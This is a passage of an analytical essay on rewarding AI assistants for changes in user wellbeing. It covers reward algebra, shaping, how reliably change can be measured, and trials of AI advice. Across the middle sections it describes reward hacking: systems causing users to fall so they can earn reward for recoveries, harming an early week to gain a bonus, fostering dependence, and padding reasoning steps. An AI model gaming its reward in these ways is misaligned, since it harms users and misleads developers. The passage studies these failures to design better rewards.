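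Brown seems right that adding up wellbeing over time is hard to reconcile with valuing a life's shape. This matters little for choosing between lives, since Dorsey points out that both ways of accounting can rank all lives identically, but it matters more for measurement. If Dorsey is right, something that happens in ten years can make a person's honest report of how they are doing this week wrong, whereas if Velleman is right, the report can be correct but omits the story of the person's life. Either way, a complete record of someone's weekly feelings would leave out what makes the improving life better.

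Bramble takes the opposite view from Campbell in *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, arguing that only whole lives go well or badly. One argument is that parents of a newborn want the child to have the best possible life, and want a happy childhood only as part of that life, not also as something good for the child at the time. Another is that a moment has no duration, whereas every pleasure and pain takes time. One objection is that we can tell a pain is bad for us without thinking about our whole lives. Bramble replies that we can do this because pain so obviously makes a life worse.

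If Bramble is right, W_t doesn't exist, so lives have no curve and the question of whether an uphill life is better is "ill-conceived". But much of the dispute could be restated in other terms. Bramble allows that we can still ask whether a pleasure contributes more to a life if it comes late rather than early. A weekly score could also still be evidence of what recent events are contributing to the person's life.

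Bramble nevertheless thinks that governments should aim for people to have "a certain life trajectory" rather than to reach a good state and stay there. This trajectory is made up of events, perhaps in a certain order, and not levels of wellbeing. For instance, Bramble thinks that some pleasures of play and friendship are available only in childhood, and that missing them limits how good a life can be. An AI system with this aim would try to make sure a child didn't miss them, even if that left less room for improvement in the child's later years.

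## What does a system maximise when it is rewarded for change?

A developer who thinks, like Glasgow, that gains are good in themselves might reward an assistant each week with the change in a user's wellbeing, W_t − W_(t−1). But reinforcement learning usually maximises the total reward over a period, not the reward in each week. The weekly changes add up to the final level of wellbeing minus the starting level, because the levels in between cancel. Maximising this total can be quite different from preferring improvement.

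The calculations below use only school algebra and assume the developer can measure wellbeing perfectly. W_0 is the user's level of wellbeing just before the system first acts, so the system cannot alter it.

### Adding up the changes

Over three weeks, the total reward is

(W_1 − W_0) + (W_2 − W_1) + (W_3 − W_2) = W_3 − W_0

W_1 and W_2 each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Over any number of weeks, all the intermediate levels cancel in the same way, which leaves W_T − W_0. Since W_0 is fixed, the system can maximise its total only by maximising W_T, the final level of wellbeing.

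Suppose a user's wellbeing starts at 5, and the system can lead them through three weeks at either 7, 7, 7 or 2, 2, 8. The first path earns a reward of 2 and the second earns 3, so the system would choose the second, although its weeks add up to 12 instead of 21. A steady climb through 6, 7, 8 also earns 3, so the system has no reason to prefer it to two terrible weeks and a recovery, even though the developer wanted to reward improvement. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this kind of reward to potential energy in physics. A hiker who walks from one mountain hut to another gains the same potential energy by any route.

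One clear advantage of the cancellation is that the system can't earn more by making things last longer. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed what can happen without it. They trained a small language model on maths problems, rewarding it for correct final answers and for each step of the solution. A second model scored the steps by judging whether they were correct. The language model learned to pad its solutions with worthless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji, because even those got positive scores. Its accuracy on a standard maths test was 11% after one pass through the training questions, compared with 31% for the same model rewarded only for correct final answers.

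When Gao and colleagues replaced the scores with differences between the scores of neighbouring steps, padding no longer increased the reward and accuracy returned to 31%. They subtracted the later score from the earlier one, so the total was the first step's score, not the last step's. An assistant rewarded for the user's current level after every message could also increase its reward by padding conversations. If the user stayed at 6, the assistant would receive 60 over ten messages and 120 over twenty, while a reward for changes would total zero in both cases. The developer could also solve this problem by adding up levels per week instead of per message.

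### Discounting brings back the levels

Let g be the discount factor, which is below 1. With no end date, the discounted sum of changes is

(W_1 − W_0) + g(W_2 − W_1) + g²(W_3 − W_2) + …

W_1 now has a weight of 1 in the first bracket and −g in the second, so 1 − g of it remains. W_2 has weights of g and −g², which leaves g(1 − g). Collecting all the terms gives

(1 − g)(W_1 + gW_2 + g²W_3 + …) − W_0

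The long bracket is the discounted sum of levels. Since 1 − g is a fixed positive number and W_0 is fixed too, anything that raises the discounted sum of levels also raises the discounted sum of changes. A system that earned changes would therefore make the same choices as one that earned levels. (The result requires levels to stay within limits, as they do on a ten-point scale.)

This happens because discounting makes it worthwhile to bring gains forward and delay losses, which keeps a user at a high level for longer. Suppose g is 0.9 and a user rises from 5 to 7 in the first week and stays there. The discounted changes add up to 2. The discounted levels add up to 70, and 0.1 × 70 − 5 is also 2. If the rise comes a week later, both calculations give 1.8.

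A reward for change would therefore rank the falling user's month slightly above the rising user's if both were possible months for one person and later weeks were the same. Discounted levels give the same ranking.

The algebra is closely related to a theorem about reward shaping, the practice of giving a learning system extra rewards as hints when the reward for the real task is rare. Parr (2024) gives an example in *Shaping* of teaching a dog to fetch slippers by rewarding it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. Hints can backfire if the system gets more reward from collecting them than from finishing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that one form of hint never changes which behaviour is best. In this form, the developer gives every state of the world a score Φ, called its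 potential, and the system receives an extra reward of gΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) at each step. Any other form of added reward can lead to worse behaviour in some environments.

If the potential is the user's wellbeing, the weekly change splits into two parts:

W_t − W_(t−1) = [gW_t − W_(t−1)] + (1 − g)W_t

The bracketed part is a hint of the safe form, so it doesn't change which behaviour is best. The remaining part is a small reward for the current level. If the developer used only the bracketed part, the total would be −W_0 whatever the system did, because each step takes back the potential that the previous step added, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains.

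Parr mentions that people who use shaping sometimes skip the discount. Here, the system favours high levels only if the discount is skipped, and even then only weakly compared with any other reward it receives. Suppose the assistant also earns points for completing tasks. With g at 0.9, a week spent one point higher on the wellbeing scale adds a tenth as much as one task point, and with g at 0.99 it adds a hundredth.

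Rewarding change can still help in training, even if the best behaviour is the same as under a level target. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that well-designed hints may speed up learning when the task's own reward is rare or delayed. Parr adds that a badly chosen potential can slow learning, but does limited damage because the best behaviour stays the same. Researchers already reward language models for progress in other tasks. In *CIGPO* (2026), a model reads evidence over several turns, and the reward for each turn before the last is the increase in the log-probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the right answer. These rewards add up to the total increase over the reading, so a roundabout route earns nothing extra.

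If there is an end date, the final week regains much of its importance because no later change subtracts its level. Over four weeks with g at 0.9, the weights on W_1 to W_4 are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and 0.729, so the final level has almost three quarters of the total weight. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes the same problem with shaping, where Ng and colleagues' guarantee can fail if training runs stop in states with different potentials. The usual remedy, which the paper credits to Grześ (2017), is to give every final state a potential of zero.

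For wellbeing, this would mean subtracting the user's whole final level one week after the end, as if it had dropped to zero. This subtraction lowers the last weight from 0.729 to 0.073 and restores the ordinary discounted sum of levels. Without discounting, the same subtraction would cancel the final level completely, and the system would have no incentive to act.

### When falls cost nothing

So far the system has been penalised whenever a user's wellbeing falls. A developer might remove that penalty, perhaps because it seems unfair to blame an assistant for a user's bad week. The system then receives a reward of 4 for a user whose wellbeing goes 5, 3, 5, 3, 5, two points for each recovery, but only 2 for a user who goes 5, 6, 7, 7, 7. It gets more reward by letting the first user fall, or making them fall, and then helping them recover.

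Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a learning system to balance a simulated bicycle and then drive it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the system for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. It drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and was not penalised on the rest. Klassen (2016) quotes their description of this behaviour in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on Ng and colleagues' paper.

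Klassen gives a simpler version in which every move costs 1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the developer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward then earns 2 and a move back costs 1, so going back and forth gains a point each time. With no discounting and no time limit, this eventually beats the 100 points for arriving. If a move in the wrong direction also loses 3 points, going forward and back costs 2, as it did before the developer added the extra reward. Parr's general rule for the undiscounted case is that the extra rewards around any loop must add up to zero. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same danger for a football-playing system rewarded for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win.

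*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions "hackable" if they rank two ways of behaving in opposite orders. Rewarding only rises ranks 5, 3, 5, 3, 5 above 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, and adding up levels does the reverse, so that pair is hackable. Discounted changes with no end date and discounted levels always rank behaviour the same way, so a system can't improve one at the expense of the other. Such agreement is rare. The paper proves that, if a system can choose its actions at random with any probabilities, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all behaviour identically or one of them treats all behaviour as equally good. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems and concludes that modern models trained on internet-scale data still exploit badly specified rewards,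 sometimes more effectively than older models did.

To remove the incentive, the developer has to charge for falls at least as much as the system earns for rises. Let k be the charge for each point of decline, and let R and F be the total rises and falls. The system then earns R − kF. Since R − F is the net change, we can rewrite this as

(W_T − W_0) − (k − 1)F

When k is 1, the system maximises the final level again. When k is below 1, it gains from every fall it can later reverse. When k is above 1, it maximises net change minus a penalty for every fall. The table gives the scores of four paths.

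| Path | Total rises | Total falls | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 5, 3, 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| 5, 6, 7, 7, 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5, 3, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third path could describe someone who gives up drinking, feels awful for two weeks and ends up much better off. With k at 2, the system ranks the gentler second path above it, even though the second path ends a point lower. Once k exceeds 2.5, the system ranks even staying at 5 above the third path.

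A high k also discourages the system from taking risks. Suppose a piece of advice has an even chance of raising someone's wellbeing by 3 points or lowering it by 2. On average it raises wellbeing by half a point. But with k at 2, the average reward is half of 3 minus half of 4, or −0.5, so the system would not give the advice. Some caution is reasonable if people suffer more from losses than they benefit from equal gains, as Loewenstein and Prelec suggest. Still, a system that avoided every temporary fall in wellbeing would advise people poorly when they needed to make a difficult change.

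### When the baseline moves

A system can also avoid being penalised for falls in wellbeing that happen when nobody is measuring. Suppose a user starts each session at 4, leaves at 7, and drops back to 4 before the next one. An assistant rewarded for the change within each session gets 3 every time. After ten sessions its total reward is 30, although the user has been better off only for a while after each session. An assistant that helped the user stay at 7 would get 3 in the first session and nothing afterwards.

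The total is the overall change plus everything the user lost between sessions. The user gained 3 points from the first arrival to the last departure and relapsed nine times by 3 points each, so the total is 3 + 27 = 30. A developer can make the total equal the overall change by measuring each change from the level at the end of the previous session. Each relapse then counts as −3, and the total is 3.

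The assistant would also lose reward when something unrelated happened between sessions, such as a death in the family. This wouldn't change which behaviour is best, because a loss that would have happened whatever the assistant did lowers the score of every possible behaviour by the same amount. It would, however, make the scores noisier and the training slower. *EmoLLM* avoided this noise because its reward covered a single conversation, but that reward gave the model no incentive to make the improvement last.

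A baseline can also move if people remember it wrongly. Suppose a user is at 7 every week but always remembers the previous week as a 6. If the developer asks how much better they feel than last week, the system earns a point every week even though nothing has changed. The terms cancel only if the number subtracted this week is the number added last week. Bahrpeyma makes the equivalent point about shaping. Under a theorem by Devlin and Kudenko (2012), developers can revise the potentials during training, but the cancellation fails if they recalculate only one of the two numbers in an old difference.

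If the reward is instead the total improvement over a baseline the system can't influence, the system has a level target. Suppose the falling user, who scored 9, 8, 7 and 6, would have scored 9, 7, 5 and 4 without the assistant. The assistant's weekly contributions are then 0, 1, 2 and 2, a total of 5. This equals the sum of the actual levels, 30, minus the sum of the levels without the assistant, 25. The assistant can't change the 25, so it can increase its reward only by raising the sum of the actual levels.

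But the comparison must be with a month in which the user never had the assistant. If the developer instead estimates each week how the user would do after losing the assistant that week, the assistant can lower the baseline by making the user dependent on it.

### A bonus that pays for a bad start

The sum of levels plus a bonus for direction, (W_1 + … + W_T) + b(W_T − W_1), was meant to keep what is good about a level target while giving some weight to the slope. It gives W_1 a weight of 1 − b, W_T a weight of 1 + b, and each week in between a weight of 1. If b is greater than 1, the first week has a negative weight, so the system can raise its score by harming the person in that week.

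With b at 2, the path 3, 7, 8, 9 scores 27 + 2 × 6 = 39, and the path 6, 7, 8, 9 scores 30 + 2 × 3 = 36. The first path scores higher only because the person starts three points worse off. If b is below 1, as in Glasgow's suggestion, lowering the first week no longer raises the score by itself. But with b at 0.5, the first week still counts half as much as the second, so the system would lower someone's first week by one point to raise their second by 0.6.

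A limit of 1 is also too high for some measures of slope. In Loewenstein and Prelec's formula, leaving aside the term for evenness, the weight on the first of n periods is 1 − β(n − 1)/2. When this weight is negative, harming the person in the first period raises the total score. That happens once β exceeds 1 with three periods, and once it exceeds about 0.04 with 52 weekly scores. Even a small bonus can therefore reward making the first week of a year worse.

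A reward in a different field has the same weakness. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) trains language models with a reward for correcting a flawed first answer, so a model can increase its reward by making the first answer worse and then correcting it. The paper reports that this happened during the project. It therefore requires the method to keep the accuracy of first answers stable, and at matched points in training, that accuracy had not fallen.

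The simplest fix is to measure the bonus from W_0, the level before the system acts. The bonus is then b(W_T − W_0), every week before the last has a weight of 1, and harming the person early can only lower the score, however large b is. But this also removes the preference for a slope. The score is then a sum of levels with extra weight on the last one, which is close to Fletcher's view of whole lives but harder to defend for a single month.

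### Looking only one step ahead

All these results assume that the system takes account of later rewards. A short-sighted system maximises only the next reward, W_t − W_(t−1). Because W_(t−1) is already fixed when the system acts, the action that produces the largest change also produces the highest next level, so the system makes the same choice whether it is rewarded for change or for level.

In the earlier example of a quarrel with a friend, soothing the user led to weekly levels of 8, 5, 5, 5, and suggesting an awkward phone call led to 5, 7, 8, 8. Suppose the user starts at 6. The first change is +2 for soothing and −1 for the call, so a short-sighted system soothes. Over all four weeks, the changes add up to −1 for soothing and +2 for the call. If the user then stays at the last level permanently, a system with discount factor g chooses the call when g is above about 0.54, whether it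 is rewarded for changes or levels.

Short-sightedness prevents some of the tricks. Spoiling the first week or staging a relapse means giving something up now for a reward later, which a short-sighted system has no reason to do. But if falls aren't penalised, it also has no reason to prefer a user who stays at 5 to one who drops to 3, since both earn zero reward.

A system can learn little when each step is rewarded only for its immediate effect. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) rewards each step in a language model's reasoning for how much it changes average accuracy. Reaching a correct conclusion often takes several steps, so accuracy stays the same for long stretches and most of the rewards are zero. The method therefore searches a limited number of steps ahead for a significant change and gives earlier steps a discounted share of it. Much useful advice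 also works slowly, and a person may follow it for months before feeling any better.

In the table below, "levels" means the user's levels from W_1 onwards, and there is no discounting unless the rule mentions it.

| What the system earns | What it maximises |
|---|---|
| Every change up to a fixed end date | The final level |
| Every change, discounted, with no end date | The discounted sum of levels |
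| Every change, discounted, up to a fixed end date | The discounted sum of levels, with extra weight on the last |
| gW_t − W_(t−1) each week, discounted, with no end date | Nothing, since every behaviour earns −W_0 |
| Rises only | Total rises, including recoveries from falls that it caused |
| Rises minus k times falls, with k above 1 | Net change minus k − 1 for every point of decline |
| The change within each session | Net change plus whatever the user loses between sessions |
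| The difference each week from a path that it can't influence | The sum of levels |
| The sum of levels plus b(W_T − W_1) | The sum of levels, with a weight of 1 − b on the first and 1 + b on the last |
| The sum of levels plus b(W_T − W_0) | The sum of levels, with a weight of 1 + b on the last |
| The next change only | The next level |

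## Can change in wellbeing be measured well enough to act on?

The previous section's calculations assumed that a developer can measure wellbeing perfectly. In practice, someone who slept badly or misread the question may answer 6 when 7 would be more accurate. Such errors make change harder to measure than level. When a developer subtracts one answer from another, the result contains the errors of both. The subtraction also removes much of the real differences between people, because those who were happier than others in March are usually still happier in April.

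### How reliable is a difference?

Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from real differences between people and not from error. If the scores are equally spread out on both occasions and the errors are unrelated, the reliability of the difference is

(mean reliability of the two measures − their correlation) / (1 − their correlation)

With reliabilities of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6, the reliability of the change score is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. Error therefore makes up half of the variation in the changes, compared with a fifth of the variation in each score.

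*Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population* (Hinz, Mehnert-Theuerkauf and colleagues, 2025) reports on 4,999 adults in Leipzig who completed the Satisfaction With Life Scale twice, about six years apart. The scale has five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life", and a total score from 5 to 35. It was reliable both times, at 0.88 and then 0.89, and the two scores correlated at 0.66. From these figures, the formula gives a reliability of 0.66 for the change in score.

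Over shorter periods people change less, so their two scores are more closely correlated and the difference between them is less reliable. Hinz and colleagues cite a study in which scores two weeks apart correlated at 0.82. If the questionnaire was as reliable there as in Leipzig, the reliability of a two-week change was only about 0.36. For a system rewarded every two weeks for improvement, nearly two thirds of the variation between people in measured improvement would then be error.

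Apps usually ask one question instead of five, which makes measured change less reliable. *An Existential-Humanistic View of Personality Change* cites an estimate by Lucas and Donnellan that single questions about life satisfaction have an average reliability of 0.72. With that reliability and the same amount of real change as in Leipzig, the reliability of a six-year difference would fall from 0.66 to about 0.39.

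Williams and Zimmerman (1996) argue in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* that textbooks have made change look less reliable than it is, partly because the usual formula assumes that scores are equally spread out before and after. Help often benefits some people much more than others, which can change the spread. If the standard deviation doubled in the first example, the reliability of the difference would be 0.62 instead of 0.5. They also note that some errors recur. If a person misunderstands a question in the same way both times, the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

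Recurring errors may explain why the change measured in Leipzig was more reliable than the formula predicts. Hinz and colleagues calculated its reliability directly, from how consistently the five answers changed together, and got 0.76. But this method counts a passing bad mood as a real change if it lowers all five answers, so 0.76 probably overstates how reliably lasting improvement can be measured.

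Even a fairly reliable measure gives little information about how one person has changed. In Leipzig, measurement error alone could raise or lower a person's score by almost 5 points when their satisfaction hadn't changed (a 95% range based on the scale's reliability and the spread of scores). If the changes in scores followed a bell curve, about three quarters were smaller than that. For most of these adults, nobody could tell with confidence whether they had become more satisfied.

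Averages over many people are much more precise. The average change among 2,000 similar adults would be accurate to within about 0.2 points, so a developer could compare two versions of an assistant without knowing which users had improved. In training, random error, like unrelated events between sessions, mainly slows learning.

Still, the same survey always gives a better estimate of level than of change. Suppose a user answers a weekly question for a year, and each answer has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The error in the average of the 52 answers has a standard deviation of 0.14. The error in the difference between the first and last answers has a standard deviation of 1.4, ten times as large. Fitting a straight line through all 52 answers reduces the error in the total rise to about 0.5, still more than three times the error in the average.

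### Scores that rise without any help

Large samples don't remove errors that all go in the same direction. The most important of these for an assistant is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low or high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. People often look for help when they feel worse than usual, so they will probably improve even if the help is useless.

The size of regression to the mean depends on the correlation between the two scores. Suppose users average 6 out of 10 and their scores a month apart correlate at 0.6. Someone who signs up at 3 is three points below average, and a month later we should expect them to be 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points below it, at 4.2. That is a gain of 1.2 points even if the assistant has no effect. For the same reason, someone who signs up at 9 will on average drop to 7.8. A company that looked only at changes would conclude that its assistant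 helped unhappy people and harmed happy ones.

*Bloom* (2025) illustrates how a before-and-after score can mislead without a comparison group. The study compared two versions of a behaviour-change app, one with a language model and one without. The average score for physical activity rose from 415 to 750 among people who had the language model, a gain of 334, and from 548 to 894 among people who didn't, a gain of 346. There is therefore no sign that the language model added anything to the activity score. Regression to the mean may account for part of both gains, as may the rest of the app or the experience of being in a study.

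Scores can also change because people start using the scale differently. A man who rates his life 5 when he compares himself with healthy friends may rate the same life 7 after a month on a hospital ward, when he compares himself with other patients. An assistant could cause such a shift. If it helps a woman notice how much her job exhausts her, she may lower her rating from 7 to 5 although her week was no worse than the one before. A reward based on the change in her rating would penalise the assistant, even though noticing her exhaustion might be her first step towards a better job.

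Hinz and colleagues tested for this problem in Leipzig and found that people used the scale the same way on both occasions. This is reassuring for ordinary adults over ordinary years, but it is weaker evidence about people who have been through an upheaval or spent months discussing their feelings with an AI assistant.

One possible remedy is to ask people to rate their past and present wellbeing at the same time, so that they use one scale for both. But memory introduces a new bias. People who have had a serious health problem tend to overrate their health before it, as Hinz, Friedrich and colleagues note in *Relationships Between Self-Rated Health at Three Time Points* (2022). Suppose a woman's wellbeing was 6 before an injury and is 7 now. If she remembers it as 8 before the injury, she will report a loss of one point instead of a gain.

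Finally, a company can calculate changes only for users who stay. The 4,812 people who missed the second Leipzig survey had started out less satisfied than those who completed it, at 25.9 against 27.0. If users whose wellbeing is falling stop opening an app, the average change among those who remain will look better than the average change among all the users who started.

### Three things to compare with

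The baseline determines how much of this a developer can correct. Suppose a group of users score 3 at sign-up and average 5 a month later. The table compares them with three baselines, using invented figures.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Apparent effect | What can still distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their earlier level | 3 | +2 | Regression to the mean, the season, a new use of the scale |
| The expected path of earlier users who started at 3 | 4.2 | +0.8 | Differences between these users and the earlier ones |
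| A randomly chosen control group | 4.6 | +0.4 | Chance, and whatever the control group did instead |

The expected path accounts for regression to the mean, because the earlier users also started low and bounced back. It doesn't account for something that affects only the new users, such as an unusually sunny spring. A control group does, because its members experience the same spring, but it shows only the average effect, not the effect on each user. A company also can't run a trial on every conversation.

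A trial in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a control group can change the conclusion. The researchers recruited 2,302 people, broadly representative of the UK population, for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Participants first chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about their situation. The researchers then randomly divided them into nine groups. Eight groups discussed their chosen topic with versions of the assistant that differed in whether the instructions stressed safety, whether they called for specific actions, and whether the assistant had the participant's personal information. The ninth group, the control, talked about hobbies or interests.

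Luettgau and colleagues asked participants to complete ten questionnaires on health, mood and wellbeing before the conversation, immediately afterwards, and two to three weeks later. They combined the answers into a single wellbeing score and calculated each person's change from the first measurement. About 95% of participants returned for the final measurement.

| Result | Personal advice | Hobbies |
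|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the assistant's advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| Followers' gain in wellbeing at the last measurement, minus that of non-followers | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Followers' rating of how much the advice helped (five-point scale), minus that of non-followers | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The last column shows that people who followed advice about their hobbies gained at least as much as those who followed the advice in the middle column. With only the middle column, a company could make a strong case to investors that its advice worked, because three quarters of users took it, and those who did improved more than those who didn't and said it had made them feel better. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, whatever the advice is about.

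The comparison between whole groups also showed no benefit from the personal advice. Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups' change in wellbeing was 0.09 lower than the control group's. Two to three weeks later, the gap was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero.

A before-and-after score could also have made the assistant look harmful. In every group, roughly 6% to 8% of participants had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at the last measurement. Without a control group, people could reasonably have suspected the advice. But the rate was about the same among participants who had talked about gardening or football, so the advice probably didn't cause the worsening.

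Whether personal information seems worth giving to the assistant also depends on the comparison group. Participants whose assistant had this information ended up 0.05 better off than those whose assistant didn't, but no better off than the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues think the information probably offset a negative effect of discussing personal problems rather than providing a benefit of its own.

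The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped or neither did. Wellbeing returned to roughly its starting level, which suggests that neither had a lasting effect. The trial also tested only a single session, whereas many people return to an assistant for months.

Repeated use is another reason to include a control group. *Tailored to you* describes a trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. Some used a model that could draw on earlier conversations or their survey answers, while others used one that had no information about them. Over the five days, people's ratings of the model's competence and usefulness, and of how close they felt to it, changed mainly because they kept using it, whichever version they had. A developer who measured only users of a personalised model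 would have attributed these changes to personalisation.

### Do ups and downs add anything to the average?

Perhaps a company could avoid before-and-after scores by asking users many times a day how they feel and studying the whole pattern. Psychologists have invented many measures of such patterns, including variability (how widely feelings range), instability (how much they jump from one answer to the next) and inertia (how strongly one feeling carries over into the next).

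*Complex affect dynamic measures add limited information* (Dejonckheere, Mestdagh and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 16 measures, including plain averages, predicted life satisfaction, depressive symptoms and symptoms of borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by unstable moods and relationships. The data came from 15 studies in which a total of 1,777 people repeatedly reported their feelings in daily life. The table shows how much of the variation between people three sets of measures could predict in cases the researchers had not used to fit their models.

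| Outcome | Average feelings only | Averages and variability | Best choice from all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 18% | 18% | 17% |
| Depressive symptoms | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Borderline symptoms | 21% | 28% | 27% |

The averages of people's pleasant and unpleasant feelings predicted life satisfaction and depression as well as all the measures combined. Adding the other measures made the predictions slightly worse because they fitted chance patterns that didn't recur in new cases. Variability improved predictions only for borderline symptoms, and there a simple standard deviation did as well as measures that account for the order of the answers.

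These results weaken the case for a hidden signal in a series of mood scores, but they don't settle whether improvement matters. None of the 16 measures captured an upward trend, and the study looked at people's wellbeing at about the same time, not later. Dejonckheere and colleagues also point out that many wellbeing questionnaires ask about a period such as the past two weeks, which may favour averages. Someone asked how often they felt sad lately will give much the same answer whether the sad days came first or last.

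*Context matters for affective chronometry* (Lapate and Heller, 2020) objects that randomly timed questions miss the most informative moments, which come just after something good or bad happens. In studies it cites, depressed and non-depressed people had similar overall levels of the stress hormone cortisol, but depressed people's levels took longer to recover after a stressful task. In another study, people who could sustain activity in a reward-related part of the brain for about 40 minutes had higher psychological wellbeing, while average activity was unrelated to it.

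This is a fair objection, and an assistant may be well placed to act on it, since users often mention when something has happened to them. But much of the evidence comes from hormones, facial muscles and brain scans measured over seconds or minutes. Lapate and Heller leave open how often researchers would have to question people to see the same thing in their reported feelings. Quick recovery is also different from an upward trajectory, because a person who bounces back from every setback to the same comfortable level has no net change.

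Better evidence should come from studies that follow people over time. *Contribution of Emotion Dynamics to Adolescent Psychosocial Well-Being* describes a plan for one that will test whether patterns in teenagers' feelings predict how their wellbeing develops over the following 18 months.

### The path people are on and the path they think they are on

Most people's wellbeing changes little over the years. *Modeling Heterogeneity in the Long-Term Trajectories of Individuals’ Well-Being* (Wollast, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) used annual surveys of 45,160 adults in New Zealand over 13 years to group people with similar paths on four measures: life satisfaction, self-esteem, social support and sense of belonging. Each measure had five groups, from low to very high, which differed mainly in their level. The largest change was a decline in the lowest group, which made up 3% to 5% of the sample.

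If most people's real change is small, measurement error will make up a large part of any change that a system measures. The people most likely to decline are already at a low level, so a developer who wants to find them can start by looking for low scores, which are easier to measure than change.

Asking people whether their lives are improving would be cheaper than following them for years, but their answers depend heavily on their age. In *Bottom‐up or top‐down?*, Busseri and Mise (2020) review studies in which people rated their past, present and expected future satisfaction. Younger adults typically think their lives are getting better and better, and older adults expect theirs to get worse. Panel studies usually find that satisfaction changes much less. On average, young adults rate their past too low and their future too high, while older adults do the reverse.

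Believing that one's life is improving steeply isn't a sign of doing well. In the studies that Busseri and Mise review, people with the best psychological health and relationships tend to see their satisfaction as stable, while pessimists and clinically depressed young adults tend to expect the largest improvements. A company that rewarded its assistant when users said their lives were improving might therefore get some of its highest scores from people who were struggling.

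People probably make these mistakes because they can't remember a year well enough to judge it. *Affect and satisfaction time dependency* explains that people asked about the last half hour recall particular events, while people asked about a whole year rely partly on general beliefs about themselves. Someone who thinks of their twenties as a time of growth may report growth without checking. The peak-end effect also distorts answers about single episodes.

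Busseri and Mise used two surveys, nine years apart, of 1,003 Americans with an average age of 54. They found that people seem to build the overall story of their lives from parts such as health, work, money and close relationships. An assistant could ask about those parts separately. The answers might show what a user has in mind when they say that life is getting better, but not whether they are right.

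### How therapists act on change

Psychotherapy is the best-tested case of using measured change to help individuals. In routine outcome monitoring, clients fill in a questionnaire regularly during treatment, often before every session. One widely used questionnaire, developed by the psychologist Michael Lambert and colleagues, has 45 questions about symptoms, relationships and everyday functioning. Software compares the client's score with an expected recovery curve, based on earlier clients who started at a similar level, and warns the therapist if the client falls too far behind it.

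Suppose a client starts at 3 on a ten-point scale, and earlier clients who started there had reached 4.5 by the fifth session. If this client is at 3.3 by then, a before-and-after score shows a small improvement, but the software flags a possible problem. The therapist can then ask what is wrong. Perhaps the client doesn't trust the therapist, has lost hope in the treatment or has had a crisis at home.

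Therapists need to be warned when clients are getting worse because they rarely notice it unaided. Hannan and colleagues (2005) asked therapists to predict which of 550 clients would end up worse off than they had started. The therapists named three clients. Forty got worse, including one of the three they had named.

Giving therapists feedback on clients' progress helps clients slightly. A meta-analysis of 58 studies by de Jong and colleagues (2021) found that symptoms improved by 0.15 standard deviations more with feedback. An average client in the feedback group would do better than about 56% of clients in the comparison group. Feedback also slightly reduced dropout. Among clients who had made less progress than expected, the effect was 0.17 standard deviations. This is surprisingly close to the overall figure, given that the warnings are meant for these clients and studies by Lambert's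 own group had found larger benefits for them.

An earlier review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, was less favourable. Kendrick and colleagues (2016) found an average difference of only 0.07 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance, and judged the evidence insufficient to support routine monitoring. The later meta-analysis included many more studies, so its estimate is probably better. Neither result suggests that knowing a client's trajectory greatly improves therapy. A warning can't help much if the therapist ignores it or has nothing better to try.

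The method works despite several of the problems described above. People usually start therapy at a low point, but so did the earlier clients, so the curve already includes the recovery that would have happened anyway. The method doesn't need to separate that recovery from the effect of therapy, because it is used to find clients who need attention, not to judge how much credit the therapist deserves. An unreliable score will sometimes cause a false alarm, but this usually takes up only a few minutes of conversation. If a clinic paid therapists according to the same score, errors would matter more, and therapists would have a reason to influence the starting measurement.

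An assistant could use change in the same way. If a user who began in distress was recovering more slowly than expected, it could ask about it or suggest human help. In Lambert's system, level also determines when to stop looking for improvement. Once a client's score is typical of people who aren't in therapy, the software prompts the therapist to consider ending treatment, even though the client could still improve.

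## How would an assistant's objective change, and what have trials found?

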